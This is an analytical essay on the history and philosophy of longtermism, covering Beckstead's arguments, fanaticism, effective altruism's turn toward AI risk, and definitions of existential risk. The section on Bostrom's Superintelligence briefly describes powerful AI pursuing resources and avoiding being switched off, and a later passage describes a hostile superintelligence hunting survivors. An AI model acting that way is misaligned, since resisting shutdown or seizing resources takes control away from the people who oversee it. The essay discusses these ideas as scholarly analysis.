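Beckstead distinguishes targeted attempts to shape the future, such as deflecting an asteroid, from broad ones, such as improving education or political institutions. People who make broad attempts hope for benefits they can't foresee in detail. He doesn't decide which kind is better. If broad attempts are better, his conclusion may not be very radical in practice, because many people already try to improve schools and governments. The enormous numbers also apply only to changes that last. If a reform makes life 1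 per cent better and its effects disappear after 500 years, it adds the value of five years, however long humanity survives.

### Do people who might never exist count?

The usual argument for person-affecting views relies on the premise that nobody can be better off existing than never existing, because someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare. Adding a happy child to the world is therefore not better for that child.

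Beckstead replies that, by the same reasoning, creating a child whose short life is full of pain would not be bad, since never existing could not be better for that child either. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion. Many people drawn to person-affecting views therefore prefer an asymmetric version, in which miserable lives make the world worse but happy lives don't make it better.

Beckstead thinks the asymmetric version has even stranger results. If only miserable lives count, extinction would be better than a future in which almost everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a painful disease that makes their lives not worth living. The view also implies that a woman should have a child who is certain to have a neutral life, neither good nor bad, rather than one with a 99.99 per cent chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01 per cent chance of a life not worth living. On this view,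 having the second child could make things worse but could not make them better.

A defender can reply that happiness may make up for suffering even though it gives nobody a reason to create happy people. The woman may then have a child who will probably flourish, because the risk is worth taking for the child's own sake. Beckstead objects that she might have a different child in each possible case, so no single child would have this good prospect. The defender could also allow one person's happiness to make up for another's suffering, which would make the mostly happy future no worse than extinction.

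But if the mostly happy future and a future in which everyone is happy are both exactly as good as extinction, they must be equally good, and they clearly aren't. To avoid this, the defender has to say that happy futures and extinction can't be ranked against each other. I think this is a serious position, and Beckstead lists similar views among those he did not examine. But a defender who takes it can no longer say that extinction would be just as good as a happy future.

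Beckstead's cases also rely on intuitions that his opponents may not share. In one, everybody freely decides not to have children, which makes everyone alive slightly better off. He thinks it would be bad for humanity to end this way. A critic can answer that it would be sad, but nobody would have lost anything. Elsewhere, Beckstead argues that moral intuitions are much less reliable than people think, and that we shouldn't reject a theory because of a few counterexamples. He recommends looking at whole classes of cases. Extinction cases may well form such a class, but they are also the cases in dispute.

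Beckstead admits that his own view also faces a counterexample. In it, a philanthropist can either pay for surgery that restores the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. Paying the couples seems to do more good, because the children would be able to see and would also enjoy everything else in life, but hardly anyone would choose that option.

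The chapter is most convincing on moderate person-affecting views, which give people who might never exist some weight, but less than other people. These views are much less useful to a critic. At half weight, the 100 centuries gained by reducing extinction risk count as 50, and at 5 per cent they count as 5, which is still better than doubling the value of this century. The comparison changes only if the weight falls below 1 per cent. Low weights also bring back the asymmetric view's problem if miserable lives keep their full weight. Suppose a child has a 95 per cent chance of a life worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of a life worth minus 100. With happy lives at 5 per cent weight, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so a neutral life would be better.

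In *What does the future ask of us?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the far future can be overwhelmingly important even on an asymmetric view, which gives happy future lives no weight but still counts preventing miserable ones. Someone with this view would want to prevent futures full of suffering but might see no reason to prevent extinction.

Beckstead made another argument in a 2014 essay, which he called "relatively atheoretical". Almost everyone thinks it is important to conserve resources for later generations, even though a conservation policy also changes which people are born. He argues that if conservation affected the quality of life of a hundred times as many people, it would be a hundred times as important. If the future may contain an enormous number of people and we can improve their lives, doing so outweighs any short-term benefit.

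The last step is the hardest, and he calls these two empirical assumptions the most questionable part of the argument. The essay may persuade people who reject the dissertation's population ethics, but it makes a different claim. They could accept the whole essay and still give no weight to preventing extinction.

### Does each extra century matter less?

A critic might instead say that good centuries matter less once there have been enough of them. The dissertation covers two versions of this idea. In one, the total value of history has an upper limit, and in the other, each extra century always adds value, but less than the one before.

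Whether Beckstead's conclusion holds depends on how high the limit is. If value stops rising after a billion good centuries, then with his probabilities the expected value of the future falls from 100 million centuries to about 200,000, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth only a fifth of a century. If the limit is a hundred billion centuries, the same reduction is worth about ten centuries and his conclusion still holds. It is hard to see what could justify choosing one limit over the other.

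Beckstead argues that it is always bad to miss a good future we could have had, and that we can judge how good another century would be without knowing how long people flourished in the past. The asteroid example supports him. A critic could reply that only future lives, not past ones, should count towards the limit. But then people living a million years from now would also start from zero, and would value their next million years as highly as we value ours, even though we had decided that those years would hardly matter.

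### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

In Beckstead's calculation, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is valuable mainly because of the 1-in-10,000 chance that the future lasts 100 trillion years. The project therefore has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of securing that future. If a chance that small can outweigh a nearly certain improvement in this century, an even smaller chance of an even longer future could outweigh that chance in turn.

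This is the problem of fanaticism, and the dissertation leaves it unsolved. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) developed the dissertation's sixth chapter into a general paradox. They imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the possible reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and he dies that night.

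There are three ways to avoid concluding that each trade is an improvement but the whole series leaves you much worse off. A reckless person accepts that the final ticket is better than the first. A timid person refuses one of the trades, however large the reward, even though it adds only a tiny risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Recklessness is roughly what other philosophers call fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also applies that term to the view that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a much greater disaster is worse.

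Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity and recklessness both have terrible consequences. If value has an upper limit, the importance of what we do here can depend on distant galaxies we can never affect, because good lives there may already have brought the total close to the limit. A timid person may also turn down an enormous benefit to avoid a trivial harm. Suppose one gamble gives her 10^10 years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads, and one hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gamble gives her 10^80 years of happy life on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years are already close enough to the limit, she should prefer the first gamble.

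Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If someone ignores every probability below one in 100,000, a chance just above that threshold can still outweigh any guaranteed benefit if the reward is large enough.

A reckless person, on the other hand, has to accept gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on for ever. The expected value is infinite, so the gamble is better than any result it could produce, and she would want to swap whatever she won for another go.

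She also has to prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. In one of the paper's examples, our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything looking for it rather than building an excellent finite society.

These are good reasons to defend a limit on value despite its drawbacks, and Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that the timid theories they study avoid both problems. A defender can add that her intuitions about 10^80 years are worthless because nobody can imagine such a number, but the same doubt applies to the intuition that recklessness is absurd.

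Beckstead and Thomas also show that thinking a limit probably exists may not be enough to avoid recklessness. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty and calculate an expected value across the theories. On this approach, if a person gives even the slightest credence to a theory with no upper limit, the combined value has no limit either, and the person must act recklessly. They accept that this could be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty.

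Being reckless might not change much in practice for now. A flourishing civilisation would probably have the best chance of discovering any source of infinite value, so someone who cared only about infinite value would still want humanity to survive, though for very strange reasons.

In 2013, Beckstead advised continuing to use expected value where it gives plausible answers, ignoring extremely far-fetched possibilities, and applying these inconsistent principles "tastefully", because nobody had found a better set. That may be the best anyone can do, but people must then judge which possibilities are too far-fetched to count, and a one-in-ten-billion chance of securing 100 trillion years might well be one of them.

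## How did the far future become a cause within effective altruism?

By the time Beckstead finished his dissertation in 2013, some of the people who founded effective altruism in Oxford had known Bostrom's arguments for about ten years. One of them worked at Bostrom's institute.

### Bostrom's institute and its neighbours

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, describes its early years in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The institute then had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, or using technology to improve people's minds and bodies. Its members also studied threats to humanity as a whole, and AI was one of several topics at the conference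 they held on these threats in 2008.

AI became a core part of the institute's academic work only later, although according to Sandberg its members had worried about AI for years. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It had grown to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. From 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed in April 2024.

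Toby Ord belonged to both Nick Bostrom's circle and the one that started effective altruism. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, traces the connection through old web pages and forum posts. Ord later wrote that Bostrom had probably told him about existential risk on the day they met in 2003. By 2004 they were working together. In 2007, Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he first proposed Giving What We Can on Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians. Bostrom helped make the charity's first logo.

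Beckstead also belonged to both camps. In 2010 he helped found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can and was already writing about existential risk. An extract from his unfinished dissertation won an essay contest that Bostrom's institute ran in 2011.

Sandberg recalls that the institute, in turn, learned from effective altruists to choose research topics by asking where its own work would make the most difference, given what other people would do anyway.

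### The sceptics at GiveWell

At GiveWell, Karnofsky spent several years arguing against the kind of reasoning that was popular in Oxford. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), he argued that a donor should give less weight to a less reliable estimate, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. She should combine the estimate with her prior idea of how much good charities usually do, so a very rough estimate should hardly change her mind.

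A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a donor expects projects to score around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. She then receives an estimate of *X* for one project, with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, her combined estimate should be *X* / (1 + *X*²). For an estimate of 1 this gives 0.5, for 10 about 0.1, and for 100 about 0.01. Past a certain point, a higher estimate makes the project look worse. Bostrom's calculation about reducing risk by 10^−20 is the sort of estimate that this method would discount heavily.

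Defenders of existential risk work wrote replies, including *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* on the forum LessWrong. The weak point in the arithmetic is the bell curve. Using it means assuming from the start that a project a hundred times better than a fairly good one is practically impossible. Someone who thinks a few projects may be vastly better than the rest would discount a high estimate much less. There is some reason to think so here, because the possible size of the future depends mostly on facts such as how long the Earth stays habitable, rather than on claims charities make to attract donors. But estimates of whether a particular project would reduce the risk at all are much less reliable, and Karnofsky's warning applies fully to them.

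Karnofsky was harsher about the Singularity Institute, the best-known organisation working on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded it in 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its aim was "Friendly AI", meaning smarter-than-human AI that is good for the world. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky declined to recommend it to donors. He thought that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made a mistake, so the institute's work might even increase the risk. He also thought it had overlooked a safer design, in which an advanced AI could be a "tool" rather than an "agent" that acts for itself, just as a map program shows the driver the best route but doesn't drive the car. And he saw few accomplishments that would justify trusting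 the institute to develop Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky answered that a tool could still be dangerous if it produced plans too complicated for anyone to check. This is a good reply to the suggestion that tools are inherently safe, but it doesn't address the complaint about the institute's record. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded some of the organisational failings and said he was fixing them.

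The two sides kept talking, and in October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one of the MIRI participants says he had come to favour technical research over strategy research at the start of that year because he thought somebody had to begin making technical progress and nobody else was going to.

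### Three essays from the summer of 2013

By then Muehlhauser had a philosophical argument to offer donors. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), published in June, he began from Beckstead's conclusion that what matters most is the long-run course of humanity's development. Beckstead suggested a way to set out the rest, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
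2. That future depends on how machine intelligence develops far more than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought the fourth step was the most doubtful, because better forecasting, research on AI strategy or the spread of effective altruism itself might help more. But the argument becomes one about AI only at the second step. He supported that step by supposing that machine superintelligence is probably inevitable, and that its values might then override every other trend. He compared this to sending a probe to distant solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. Events on Earth can affect those systems only by changing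 what is on the probe.

The comparison works only if one AI system, or a few with similar values, will end up in control of nearly everything. If different governments and companies still control many separate systems, the quality of those governments will still matter a great deal, as will other efforts to improve the world. Muehlhauser himself listed this assumption among those that might be false.

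In July he wrote the list of four focus areas, under the username lukeprog. He listed the far future third, after poverty and "meta" work such as promoting effective altruism, and before animal suffering. He named only two organisations working on the far future, Bostrom's institute and MIRI. He also recorded an objection from Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher. They argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, people might do more to secure that value by reducing poverty or building up effective altruism than by trying to influence the far future directly.

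The list was still drawing criticism in 2022, when one reader complained that it had made these four areas seem like the only ones, when the movement should have been looking for causes nobody had thought of yet. If that reader was right, the list also gave the far future a permanent place beside poverty at a time when only two organisations were working on it.

Peter Singer, the most famous of these writers, co-wrote the August essay, *Preventing human extinction* (Beckstead, Singer and Wage, 2013). It made Parfit's case about extinction with an example from the past. It asked readers to suppose that the Toba supervolcano eruption about 70,000 years ago had wiped out our ancestors, as some scientists think it nearly did. The suffering at the time would have been trivial next to the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since.

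Singer had endorsed the far-future premise, 41 years after his essay on famine. He and his two co-authors listed asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as risks, but did not mention AI. They declined to say whether preventing extinction should come before helping the poor, and said the best way to prevent it might be to improve the lives of people alive today. They recommended investigating the risks further or paying others to do so.

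### What would you fund if you had unlimited money?

A wealthy anonymous donor asked Beckstead and Carl Shulman, a research associate at Bostrom's institute, roughly this question. Their answer is the best evidence from the period of what people who already accepted the far-future premise thought it implied. In *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, Beckstead and Shulman (2013) told the donor that they would measure success mainly by very long-run consequences for humanity, as in Beckstead's dissertation.

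They then named five causes that they would investigate first:

- immigration reform, because many people in poor countries could produce far more in rich ones
- better forecasting, because it would help societies to prepare for many different problems
- "philanthropic infrastructure", such as GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, because it could later support whatever cause turned out to be best
- global catastrophic risk, because preventing human extinction has an unusually clear connection with the long run
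- research on research itself, to make scientific findings more reliable and easier for outsiders to use.

AI appears under the fourth heading, together with advanced biological weapons. Beckstead and Shulman described the idea that new technologies might pose some of the largest risks as "an unusual view we take seriously". As examples of useful projects in that area, they gave tracking asteroids, making the food supply more resilient, monitoring disease and campaigning against nuclear proliferation.

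The premise affected their choices. A donor who cared mainly about the next few decades would look for the cheapest way to add healthy years of life or raise the incomes of the poor, and would probably spend the money in developing countries. Beckstead and Shulman gave more weight to economic output, good institutions and the flow of scientific knowledge to policymakers, because these would help humanity deal with later dangers. They thought this made for "a closer contest" between the two kinds of work, a much weaker claim than that poverty no longer mattered.

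The list was provisional, because they planned to fund these five areas at first mainly to learn how the areas compared with others. They may also have chosen causes that a newcomer would find reasonable, though they were bold about the premise itself. Still, Muehlhauser had started from the same dissertation five months earlier and arrived at Friendly AI, because he also believed that superintelligence would decide nearly everything about the future. Without a belief of that kind, a person who cares about the next billion years has as much reason to fund immigration reform as computer science.

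When one reader asked why AI should count as a risk comparable to the others, the reply cited a survey of experts at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimates for the 21st century made AI more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to cause human extinction, but less likely to kill at least a billion people. So a donor who mainly wanted to prevent mass deaths might reasonably have started with war or disease, while one who cared most about whether humanity had a future had a reason to start with AI. The estimates deserve little weight, because the conference was organised by people who worried about such risks and nobody had a track record of predicting extinction. But they help explain why AI rose in importance once people accepted the far-future premise.

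Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation Good Ventures with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, wrote that the plan sounded much like what her foundation was already doing with GiveWell. Shulman agreed, but suspected that he and Beckstead cared more than GiveWell did about the long-term course of civilisation. Tuna answered that both organisations cared about it deeply. So by the end of 2013 the movement's largest donors were at least willing to say that they cared about the long-term future, even though GiveWell's recommended charities still worked on poverty and disease.

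### Superintelligence and the conference at Google

In *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014), Karnofsky explained why he still held back by distinguishing two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the question into steps, makes a best guess at each one and accepts whatever follows. Beckstead's argument has this form. In cluster thinking, she looks at the question from several angles and limits how much any one of them can count, so that a single argument with an enormous number in it can't settle the matter. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was useful for finding new ideas, but trusted cluster thinking more for making decisions. A month later, in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, he gave future generations a good deal of moral weight but did not accept that reducing extinction risk must therefore be far more important than all other good work.

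This is a sensible way to guard against clever but mistaken arguments, but it meant that Karnofsky never had to say which of Beckstead's steps was wrong. Someone in 1750 who reasoned this way about slavery, giving plenty of weight to what respectable people believed, might have set aside a sound argument against it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same summer. It includes two claims he had published earlier. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The second is that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. If both are right, a powerful AI could be dangerous even if nobody meant it to do harm.

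Bostrom was in effect defending the second step of Muehlhauser's argument, that the future depends above all on machine intelligence. Muehlhauser had said so a year earlier, while the book was still in preparation. Beckstead had already supplied the reason to care about the distant future.

Bostrom's book was a bestseller. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later became head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Parfit reportedly thought it important. This praise made the subject much easier to raise with donors and newcomers. The institute's funding rose substantially afterwards.

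The change was obvious to an outsider by August 2015, when EA Global, the movement's main conference, met at Google's headquarters in California. A photograph in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) shows Bostrom and Musk discussing AI risk on a panel with Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, and two AI safety researchers. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who supported effective altruism, reported for Vox that existential risk, especially AI, had dominated the weekend. He was worried because some attendees had told him that even a minute chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would outweigh the fight against poverty. He objected that one could use numbers as large as Bostrom's to justify almost anything.

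Matthews had a point about people who argued from tiny probabilities, but Muehlhauser thought superintelligence was likely and that its effects would be decisive. Matthews had also attended just one conference, in Silicon Valley, where one would expect an unusual number of programmers. His report is good evidence that AI had become prominent among committed members, but much weaker evidence about how most effective altruists gave their money.

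People moved away from AI work as well as toward it. Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, where his first task was to look into nutrition science and other possible areas for grants. Karnofsky, who was leading the project, made AI risk one of its priorities in 2016.

### Were they persuaded, or had they planned it?

William MacAskill has said that he changed his mind slowly. In 2022 he wrote that the idea of helping unknown future people at first left him cold, but that the arguments eventually persuaded him. On this reading, effective altruists asked how to do the most good, began with poverty because the evidence was best there, and then extended their reasoning from people far away to people in the future.

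Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks this gets the history wrong. She spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, collected more than 12,000 documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them. She concludes that, from the start, the movement presented itself to the public and new recruits as being about poverty, while among its core members it was about existential risk, AI and other concerns of the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

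Her dates make it hard to argue that the movement's leaders discovered these ideas late. Besides Ord and Beckstead, she cites a 2007 post in which Shulman set out priorities very close to those of the 2020s. Beckstead was studying existential risk in 2010 and 2011 while presenting himself in the media as someone who gave to the global poor. In 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to begin with poverty or animals and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. He could, however, have been unsympathetic to those arguments in 2009 and persuaded by 2012.

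She also found an unusually frank remark by Jonas Vollmer, who helped lead the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving. He said in 2018 that the group prioritised long-term causes, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". This shows that at least one organisation knew that what attracted donors differed from what it cared about most. In 2014, a member of Giving What We Can had already warned against keeping poverty as a façade.

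Gleiberman goes further in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She claims that its main intellectual architects were all "directly or peripherally" involved in transhumanism, and that work on poverty was only a stepping stone. This is much less convincing. Ord worked for years on the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes and gave away a large part of his own income, which would be strange if poverty were only a pretext. Karnofsky, who would later control far more money than anyone in Oxford, publicly refused to endorse the leading AI risk organisation in 2012. The supposedly hidden agenda was also on public websites in 2013, once with Singer's name on it.

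Many early advocates of preventing extinction held transhumanist views, including Bostrom and Sandberg, but people can want to prevent extinction without being transhumanists. Anyone who accepts Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars has a reason to prevent it, whatever they think about living for a thousand years or uploading their mind to a computer. The causes Beckstead and Shulman chose to investigate first also included immigration and research integrity, which would be odd choices for a transhumanist with unlimited money.

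Gleiberman's method also makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. She gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about how to communicate effective altruism, where one would expect people to discuss how to present it. She interviewed nobody, because she thought members would be less candid with her than with one another. She may be right, but a dated post can only show when somebody wrote about an idea, not how strongly he believed it or why he talked about something else on television. A speaker might leave out existential risk to mislead his audience, or because time is short and malaria nets are easier to explain. Gleiberman herself doesn't doubt that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good.

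The two accounts partly describe different people. Several of the Oxford founders took existential risk seriously before the movement had a name, so they were not late converts. GiveWell's leaders and many ordinary members came to share this concern later, after years of public argument. How far the founders deliberately kept quiet about it in the early years remains an open question. Answering it would probably require private letters and minutes from about 2009 to 2012, or frank interviews with the people who wrote them.

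## Did "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" mean the same thing?

In their 2013 advice to a donor, Beckstead and Shulman called catastrophes that could destroy humanity "global catastrophic risks" or sometimes "existential risks", as if the terms were interchangeable. Others in the small field used "global catastrophic risks" for disasters that most of humanity would survive. A donor who offered to fund work on global catastrophic risks could therefore have funded quite different things, depending on whose definition she was given.

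### What the definitions cover

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In 2013 he specified that he meant its potential for *desirable* development. With that word, the definition includes a civilisation that lasts for a billion years and settles the galaxy under the rule of torturers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

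"Global catastrophic risk" has never had such a settled meaning. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book with that title in 2008. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online guide to the movement's ideas, summarises their definition as any risk that could cause serious harm on a global scale, which includes existential risks. In their introduction, the editors treated ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage as clearly enough to qualify, and ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars as clearly too little, but they set no exact threshold between the two.

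In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Karnofsky was concerned with anything that could reverse, halt or substantially slow the worldwide rise in living standards. His list of seven dangers included an oppressive government taking over a large part of the world and a failure to keep innovating. He thought it quite unlikely that any of the seven would kill everyone in the next hundred years or so.

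The definition in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) was closer to Beckstead's idea of a trajectory change. It covered risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse, and its examples ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Open Philanthropy later published a glossary with a different test, based on how much a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe that "endangers billions of people".

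The table applies these definitions to four outcomes. In the nuclear war example, hundreds of millions of people die, and civilisation then recovers completely.

| Definition | Pandemic kills a billion people | Nuclear war, then full recovery | Extinction | Permanent world dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | Only if humanity never recovers | No | Yes | Yes, if it rules out most of what humanity could have achieved |
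| Existential risk: Ord, 2020 | Only if humanity never recovers | No | Yes | Yes, if it destroys humanity's potential |
| Global catastrophic risk: Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it does serious harm |
| Global catastrophic risk: Open Philanthropy, 2014 | Only if it changes the long-term trajectory | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Global catastrophic risk: Open Philanthropy, later glossary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only because the glossary lists it |

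Published definitions all count human extinction as both an existential risk and a global catastrophic risk. In conversation, though, some specialists used "global catastrophic risk" only for disasters that leave survivors, and others used "existential risk" only for extinction.

The dictatorship doesn't fit easily into any definition based on deaths, because a stable regime might keep everybody alive. The glossary's question about endangering billions of people doesn't obviously cover it either. The dictatorship still qualifies as a global catastrophic risk, because the glossary names a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential risk and makes existential risks a subset of global catastrophic ones.

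The pandemic is harder still to classify, because even someone who lived through it and knew the death toll could not know whether civilisation would recover over the following centuries. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, avoided both terms partly for this reason.

### Why the name affects what people fund

As an invented example, suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. The first lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people by one percentage point, which saves 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million lives in expectation. The second lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, which saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 people alive today in expectation. A donor who wants to prevent deaths in a global catastrophe should choose the first, which saves more than twelve times as many people.

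If humanity would certainly recover from the pandemic, though, the first project does not reduce existential risk, so a follower of Bostrom's maxipok rule would have to choose the second. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that civilisation would never recover, the first project also lowers existential risk, by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 percentage points, five times as much as the second. The two projects reduce existential risk equally when the chance of never recovering is 1 per cent, so the choice can depend on a probability that is not part of either term's definition.

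### The 2008 survey

When one of Beckstead and Shulman's readers asked about AI, the reply relied on a survey from a conference that Bostrom's institute held in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
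|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom.

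Of the eight risks, AI ranked seventh as a cause of a million deaths, joint fifth for a billion, and joint first for extinction. Its probability was 5 per cent for both a billion deaths and extinction, so on a literal reading, any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the medians imply that only about 1 per cent of those that killed a billion people would cause extinction.

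The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers without stating how many people took part. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Every question was about deaths, so the table had no row for a world dictatorship. Several respondents named totalitarian world government when asked what was missing.

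### Would humanity recover?

Beckstead was at Open Philanthropy when he wrote his 2015 essay, which explained why its staff worked on disasters short of extinction. He was arguing with people who shared his view of the far future. He associated Bostrom's institute and MIRI with the position that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so that only extinction would much affect its long-term prospects.

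He distinguished level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which kill everyone. He thought level 1 events were much more likely for nearly every danger he knew of. If civilisation might never fully recover from one, level 1 events could together threaten the long-term future about as much as level 2 events.

He doubted recovery mainly because nobody knows why civilisation has done so well recently. He asked historians whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable. David Christian thought that some very general parts of it, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought that it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe and that without this culture nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that destroyed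 this culture might end scientific progress for good.

Past disasters offer little reassurance that humanity would fully recover from a global catastrophe. The First World War, the 1918 flu and the Second World War each killed about 5 per cent of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed far more, between 17 and 45 per cent on the estimates Beckstead used, but it came before the rapid progress that he feared losing. He compared humanity to a sapling that loses 40 per cent of its branches. Someone who knows almost nothing about trees could hardly be confident that it would still grow to full size.

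Beckstead also described how the damage might become permanent. Science could stall for so long that a second disaster killed the survivors, or that people used up the fossil fuels before finding a replacement. An authoritarian state could become dominant and use later technology to remain so. Less careful scientists working for such a state might then develop advanced AI, which would make a fatal mistake more likely. Preventing a pandemic could therefore also reduce AI risk.

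He considered whether a catastrophe might help, for instance by frightening people into preparing for worse. He answered that such lessons tend to be narrow. People often cite the 1918 flu when they argue for better defences against disease, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

The essay gives good grounds for doubting that recovery is certain, but it can't show how likely failure is. Beckstead gave no probability of failure, but guessed that recovery was "significantly more likely than not". Ignorance about progress is compatible with either a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. Survivors would also have books and working machines to learn from, which the first industrialists lacked.

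The 2008 medians show roughly how much depends on this. For natural pandemics, they imply a 4.95 per cent chance of a disaster that kills at least a billion people but not everyone, and a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction. A failure rate of about 1 per cent would make the two outcomes equally important for the long-term future. The equivalent rate is about 11 per cent for nuclear war and 25 per cent for engineered pandemics. Beckstead's level 1 includes smaller disasters than the survey's middle column, so his argument would need somewhat lower rates.

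The calculation does not work for AI, because the medians leave no lesser disasters to count. Beckstead also treated AI as a possible exception. He quoted Muehlhauser's argument that some people would probably survive a war or a plague in bunkers, while a hostile superintelligence could look for the survivors and deal with them. Beckstead thought that deliberate misuse of AI was arguably more likely than extinction by an AI with the wrong values, but he called this the most debatable of his examples. His argument therefore gave people who cared about the far future more reason to work on pandemics and nuclear war. It added much less to the case for working on AI, which was already strong when they counted only extinction.

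### What each name was good for

"Existential risk" covers losses that can never be recovered, which are the ones that mattered in Bostrom's argument. The term is hard to apply because it requires predicting the distant future and deciding what would make it good. It also sounds like a synonym for extinction, so newcomers tend to miss that it includes a permanent dictatorship.

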